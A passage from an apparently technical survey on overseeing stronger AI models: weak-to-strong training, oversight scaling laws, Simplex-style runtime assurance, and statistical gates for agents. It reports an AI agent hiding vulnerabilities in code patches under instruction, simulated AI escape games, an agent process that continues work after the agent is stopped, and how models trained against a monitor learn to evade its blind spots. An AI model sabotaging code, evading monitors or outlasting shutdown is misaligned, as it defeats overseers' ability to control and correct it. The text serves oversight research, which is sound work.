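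Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to make its answers without a critique more like its answers with one. Phi-4's average on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Qwen3-4B, trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% on science questions but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The training used only critiques that led to a correct answer, so it needed an answer key, which the weak model did not supply.

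### Transferring a change instead of a skill

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, ask a small model for something else: how its own training changed it. They take a small model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics problems. They then push the large model's probabilities in the same direction. In the ideal version of the method, the large model ends up with

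$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

where $y$ is an answer, $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ are the small model's probabilities, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps the large model closer to where it started. With $\alpha = 1$ and a choice between two ways to continue, the result might be:

| | Check the result | Guess |
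|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 20% | 80% |
| Small model after training | 40% | 60% |
| Large model at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Large model if it imitates the small one | 40% | 60% |
| Large model if it applies the small one's change | 73% | 27% |

Imitating a small model can make a larger one worse, even when training has improved the small model. In experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition, and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. Imitating the teacher lowered the larger model's score to about 50%, while applying the change that training had made to the teacher raised it to 63.1%. The second method also raised the score of Qwen3-4B, which was further ahead of the same teacher, from 72.5% to 77.6%.

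The signal becomes unreliable where the large model writes text that the small one would rarely produce. Feng and colleagues suggest this is why training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens worked less well than training on answers of up to 2,000. The method also doesn't show that a weak model can judge a strong one, because it reuses what the small model learned from rewards that came from checking answers against known solutions.

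### When the supervisor is a person

People don't have an answer key for many of the questions they ask an AI, and they may trust it too much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge GPT-4's answers on subjects they didn't know well, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Neither of the two simple aids tested improved accuracy overall, though showing participants arguments for both possible answers did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

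Deference is a particular problem for weak-to-strong training. If the weak supervisor accepts whatever the strong model proposes, the labels contain the strong model's errors, and training on them can't correct those errors.

### How oversight declines with the gap

The law of requisite variety doesn't say how quickly overseers fall behind as AI improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this by having language models play against each other, one as an overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

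$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then related each game rating $E$ to the model's general ability $g$, for which they used ratings from a public site where people compare chatbots:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

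Below $g_1$ a model is too weak to play properly, and above $g_2$ it already plays as well as it ever will. Between them, the slope $m$ is how many game points each point of general ability is worth. The estimates below are for an opponent 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
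| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer spots sabotage in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI escape | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The figure for backdoor code must depend on extrapolating the fitted lines beyond the models tested, because even the strongest saboteurs won only about half of their games against the weakest reviewers. More capable saboteurs won more often because their sabotaged programs worked more often, not because they hid their backdoors better.

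### Chains of overseers

These estimates already allow for a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead in general ability, each general point is worth one game point to both sides, and the game favours the overseer by 400 points when general ability is equal:

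| Steps | Gap in general ability per step | Success per step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one adds another chance to fail, so four steps are best here. If the game favours neither side, adding steps lowers the success rate from 1.0% with one step to 0.8% with two and 0.3% with four. A chain can therefore help only when overseers already have an advantage.

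The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that loses to its overseer can safely oversee the next model. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other. For example, if every model in the chain has the same blind spot, a backdoor that passes the first reviewer will probably pass the rest.

### Small readers and weak supervisors

A probe reads conclusions that the large model has already reached. A weak supervisor is much larger than a probe, but it has to work out its own answers to a task that may be too hard for it. Both methods rely on knowledge already in the large model, but the supervisor must be good enough at the task for its labels to draw that knowledge out. GPT-4's success with a weak teacher is therefore not evidence that a single vector could steer GPT-4, and a probe's high AUROC is not evidence that a weak model could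 have supplied the probe's training labels.

Vitenko tested a mixture of the two, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model's autoencoder to describe converted activations from the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models. At each point, the small and large models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to doubt it. The descriptions barely reflected that difference, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. They were mostly about the shared text and contained little specific to the larger model.

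A developer who trains a probe on a weak model's labels relies on both a small monitor and a weak supervisor. If the weak model labels sarcastic reviews by their literal meaning, the probe may learn to predict those labels rather than what the reviews actually mean. Its AUROC could still be close to 1 on further examples labelled by the same weak model.

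## What guarantee could a small monitor or steering module offer?

A probe's AUROC describes how well it did on a particular set of examples. An engineering guarantee also covers cases that nobody has tested. It promises that the output will stay within stated limits as long as the system and its disturbances do. To give one, an engineer needs a defined output, a model of how the system responds, a bound on the model's error and an actuator strong enough for the largest disturbance covered. A test on the full system then catches mistakes in the rest. Developers of language models have only some of these:

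| Requirement | What exists for language models |
|---|---|
| Defined output | Partly: a probe's reading or a judge model's score, either of which can differ from the behaviour that matters |
| Model of the system | Partly: linear models of a single pass, but none for a whole steered answer |
| Bound on the model's error | Only estimates from sampled prompts |
| Enough actuator strength | Yes for blocking an answer, but not for steering, which can backfire or damage other abilities |
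| Test on the full system | Yes, but only for the prompts tested |

The missing error bound is the most serious gap, because the small-gain condition needs a worst-case figure. The stability proofs for feedback steering have the same problem, since they depend on constants that developers can only estimate.

Testing alone can't fill this gap. In Li, Li and Chen's *AURORA* (2025), language models used simplified models of eight physical systems to design controllers for them. A design counted as a success only if it also kept the full model of the system stable, so the test was a final check on a mathematical argument. For language models, there is usually no such argument behind the test. Perrier criticizes current alignment methods on similar grounds and suggests that bounds that hold with high probability may be more practical than absolute guarantees.

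### Letting a simple controller take over

Engineers often have to rely on components they can't verify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital patient who controls a morphine pump. Nobody can verify the patient, so the rest of the system has to be safe whatever the patient does.

Sha's Simplex architecture applies this idea to control. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when the system nears a safety boundary. Engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance.

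The switch has to happen before the system reaches the safety limit. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides on Sha's work, points out that nobody can prevent a collision by stopping a car just before it hits the wall. The decision module therefore uses a recovery region $S$, which contains the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give a switching rule of this form:

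$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{complex}}) \in S \\ u_{\text{simple}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, and $F$ predicts the next state if the system carries out the command.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so it is in the recovery region if the wall is at least that far away. The car is 10 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second, and the complex controller commands it to accelerate to 4 metres per second over the next second. That would leave the car 6.5 metres from the wall when it needs 8 to stop, so the decision module brakes instead. If the command had been to hold the speed steady, the car would have been 7 metres away and needed 4.5 to stop, so the module would have allowed it.

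The system stays safe because the module accepts only commands that leave the system in the recovery region, and the simple controller keeps it there. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older and simpler 747 design, can handle.

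The F-16 fighter has a system that can override an unverified controller, in this case the pilot. It repeatedly simulates a recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up, and takes over when the simulated path comes too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds before the system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

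The guarantee depends on how accurately the system's model predicts the aircraft's motion. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a related system on a modified F-16. This system blends the pilot's commands with a backup turn instead of switching abruptly, and its model uses only eight variables. The aircraft passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. But the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands. A small safety margin would have covered the excess.

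### What would a language model fall back on?

In a Simplex arrangement, the language model takes the pilot's place as the complex controller, and the plant is whatever the model acts on, such as a company's files. Developers then need to predict what the model's actions will do, but they don't need to model its activations.

This is feasible for some technical work. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering tasks. AI agents make proposals, a rules engine checks them, and the system falls back on validated software, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. Less structured tasks have no such software. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that agents want to make to cloud infrastructure, but the gate's judgement of what a change means is still probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026) borrows the Simplex separation to evaluate industrial advice from language models,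 but states that it does not inherit Simplex's formal guarantees.

A probe could trigger the switch, much as deployed probes already trigger a second check. But a score just below the probe's threshold suggests only that the model is probably behaving well. The fallback might still fail one step later, because the threshold doesn't mark the edge of a recovery region.

The fallback is easiest to define when the model is answering a single question. The model can refuse, and usually nothing outside the conversation has changed, although a refusal can hurt someone who urgently needs medical information. Handing over to a person also works if someone is available, understands the situation and has time to act. Until that person takes over, the system needs a safe way to wait.

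Stopping an agent mid-task can do harm. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop somewhere safe, while a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle. An agent moving customer records between two databases can be more like the aircraft. If it deletes each batch before saving the copy, stopping it between those two steps loses the batch.

Stopping the agent may not stop its work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a new task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Operators have to disable that task before they stop the agent, and they may be unable to undo changes the agent has already made to other organisations' systems. The EU's AI Act requires a stop control to leave the system in a safe state, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a halted agent may not be in one, depending on which parts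 operators stopped and what they preserved.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect and reverse an agent's actions, as well as switch it off, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. Developers can make this easier by arranging the work so that a safe fallback exists at every step. For example, if the agent copies all the records and checks them before deleting any, operators can stop it at any point without losing data. Actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a confidential file, have to be checked before the agent takes them.

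*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) extends Simplex to unverified fallback controllers. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this can work because the system keeps the last recovery plan that passed a check and follows it if the fallback can't produce a better one. An agent could similarly prepare an undo plan before each step, but something reliable would still have to predict what that plan would do.

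The F-16's designers also worried that the fallback could cause harm. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### When the model can try again

A gate that checks each action separately gets weaker if the agent can keep proposing new ones. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a test that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions. If its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of $k$ unsafe proposals is

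$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. The agent doesn't have to be trying to deceive the gate, because ordinary retries are enough.

Wan and colleagues' solution is to approve a whole set of actions in advance and limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. If that chance is at most 0.01% at each step, the total chance over 100 steps is at most 1%, plus the risk that the fallback or the original safety analysis is wrong. This bound holds for any agent, even a hostile one that replaces the original halfway through.

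The proof requires that the agent cannot bypass the gate and that the gate chooses the approved set without new information from the agent. A fixed list of folders that the agent may edit meets the second condition, but an activation probe does not, because its input comes from the model it is supposed to restrain. A probe can still add a useful warning, but this guarantee would have to come from the list.

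Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any gate can achieve with incomplete information. Suppose that sending a file is useful in one situation and harmful in another, but the gate receives the same evidence in both. If it allows the action 90% of the time in the first situation, it must also allow it 90% of the time in the second. No rule can avoid this trade-off without better evidence, such as a probe reading that differs between the two situations.

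### Choosing a threshold from observed errors

Conformal methods turn past scores or errors into a statistical guarantee without a model of the system. In the simplest version, a developer runs a probe on 99 harmful requests and sets the threshold for flagging at the fifth-lowest score. If a new harmful request comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, however good or bad the probe is. But a bad probe's threshold will be so low that it also flags many harmless requests.

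This guarantee no longer holds if new requests differ from those used to set the threshold. Google's linear probe missed far more attacks in long prompts than in short ones, so a threshold set on short prompts would have guaranteed almost nothing for long ones.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this assumption by adjusting the system as it runs. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score $U(a)$. Overseers, which are usually weaker models, score the same actions. The penalty $\Delta(a)$ adds up how far their scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

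$$U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a).$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the system more cautious, and at a high enough value it always chooses the default. After each action, someone reports a loss $\ell$, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and the system updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore cancels 19 harmless ones, which is exactly the target rate. This is integral control, like the cruise controller that adds up its past speed errors.

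If $\bar\lambda$ is the level at which the system always chooses the default, the average loss over the first $n$ actions satisfies

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value. The proof is short. Each harmful action raises $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ can never go more than one step above $\bar\lambda$, because there the system chooses only the safe default. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and $\lambda$ starts at 0, the bound is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 11,000.

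Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software repairs. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, using different amounts of work. In about half of the tasks, the researchers told the agent to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch ten times to provide the overseers' scores. The last column below, calculated from the published results, shows how many tasks the system would solve by choosing at random between the simplest and most thorough patches, in proportions that accept the same share of vulnerable patches.

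| Target | Vulnerable patches accepted | Tasks solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the simplest patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the overseers added little. At the same risk, the system solved about one to three more tasks out of 300 than random choice would have, a gain of less than one percentage point. Most of the control came from counting failures rather than from the overseers' ability to recognise a vulnerability.

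In a text-based adventure game, an agent's rate of ethical violations was 21.5% without oversight, 10.9% with a target of 10%, and 6.2% with a target of 5%. With a target of 15%, the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight.

### What the statistical guarantee leaves out

The bound covers an average, not each action, so it offers little assurance when a single failure is unacceptable. At a target of 5%, it allows 500 harmful actions in 10,000, and these could all occur in a row. In the basic version, 10,000 harmless actions lower $\lambda$ by 150, so about 526 harmful ones could follow in a row before it returned to its starting value. In the software test, the researchers kept $\lambda$ from falling below zero, which limits such a run. Even so, Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

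The guarantee still holds when the kind of task changes, because the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about where the tasks come from. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through a test, the rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the target.

Changes in what people can observe are more dangerous. If reviewers used to find every harmful action but now find only half, the system can hold the reported rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. Late reports only delay the correction, as long as the delay has a limit. The guarantee also fails if the default becomes harmful, as doing nothing would during a medical emergency. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the default, its penalty is zero and no value of $\lambda$ can block it.

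A probe could be one of the overseers, since the method accepts any score. The guarantee would still depend on someone finding out which actions caused harm.

### Systems that adapt to their monitor

The vibrations that an engineer's model of a beam leaves out follow the same laws whichever controller is attached, so a bound on the mismatch between the beam and the model stays valid when the controller changes. But physical faults can alter a plant's dynamics, which can make the original recovery region in Simplex wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) extend Simplex to such faults by adding a monitor for these changes and a fallback controller designed to tolerate them.

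A language model trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, so an error rate measured before that training may be far too low afterwards, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Suppose a monitor recognises 98 out of 100 equally common kinds of harmful action. About 2% of harmful actions get through if the model's behaviour is unrelated to the monitor's blind spots, but all of them do if the model comes to use only the two kinds the monitor misses. The average error rate no longer holds after such a change, but a worst-case bound would still hold as long as the new model satisfied the bound's assumptions.

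One reply is to keep a monitor out of training. If its readings never affect the training signal, training does not directly favour behaviour that the monitor misses. This is a good reason to reserve at least one monitor for testing, but doing so only reduces the pressure towards such behaviour and does not remove it.

Training for other purposes can still make a probe less accurate, as it did for the deception probes that failed after models were rewarded only for correct answers. After the model's release, users can also search for prompts that the monitor misses.

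Developers can reintroduce the pressure by using the monitor to choose between models. Suppose they train ten versions with the same hidden flaw, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing the monitor's test. The chance that at least one passes is 89%, and they would release a version that passed. The same thing happens more slowly if they retrain the model after each alarm until the alarm stops. To keep the monitor independent, they would have to find the cause of an alarm by other means and check the repair with a test they had not used to choose it.
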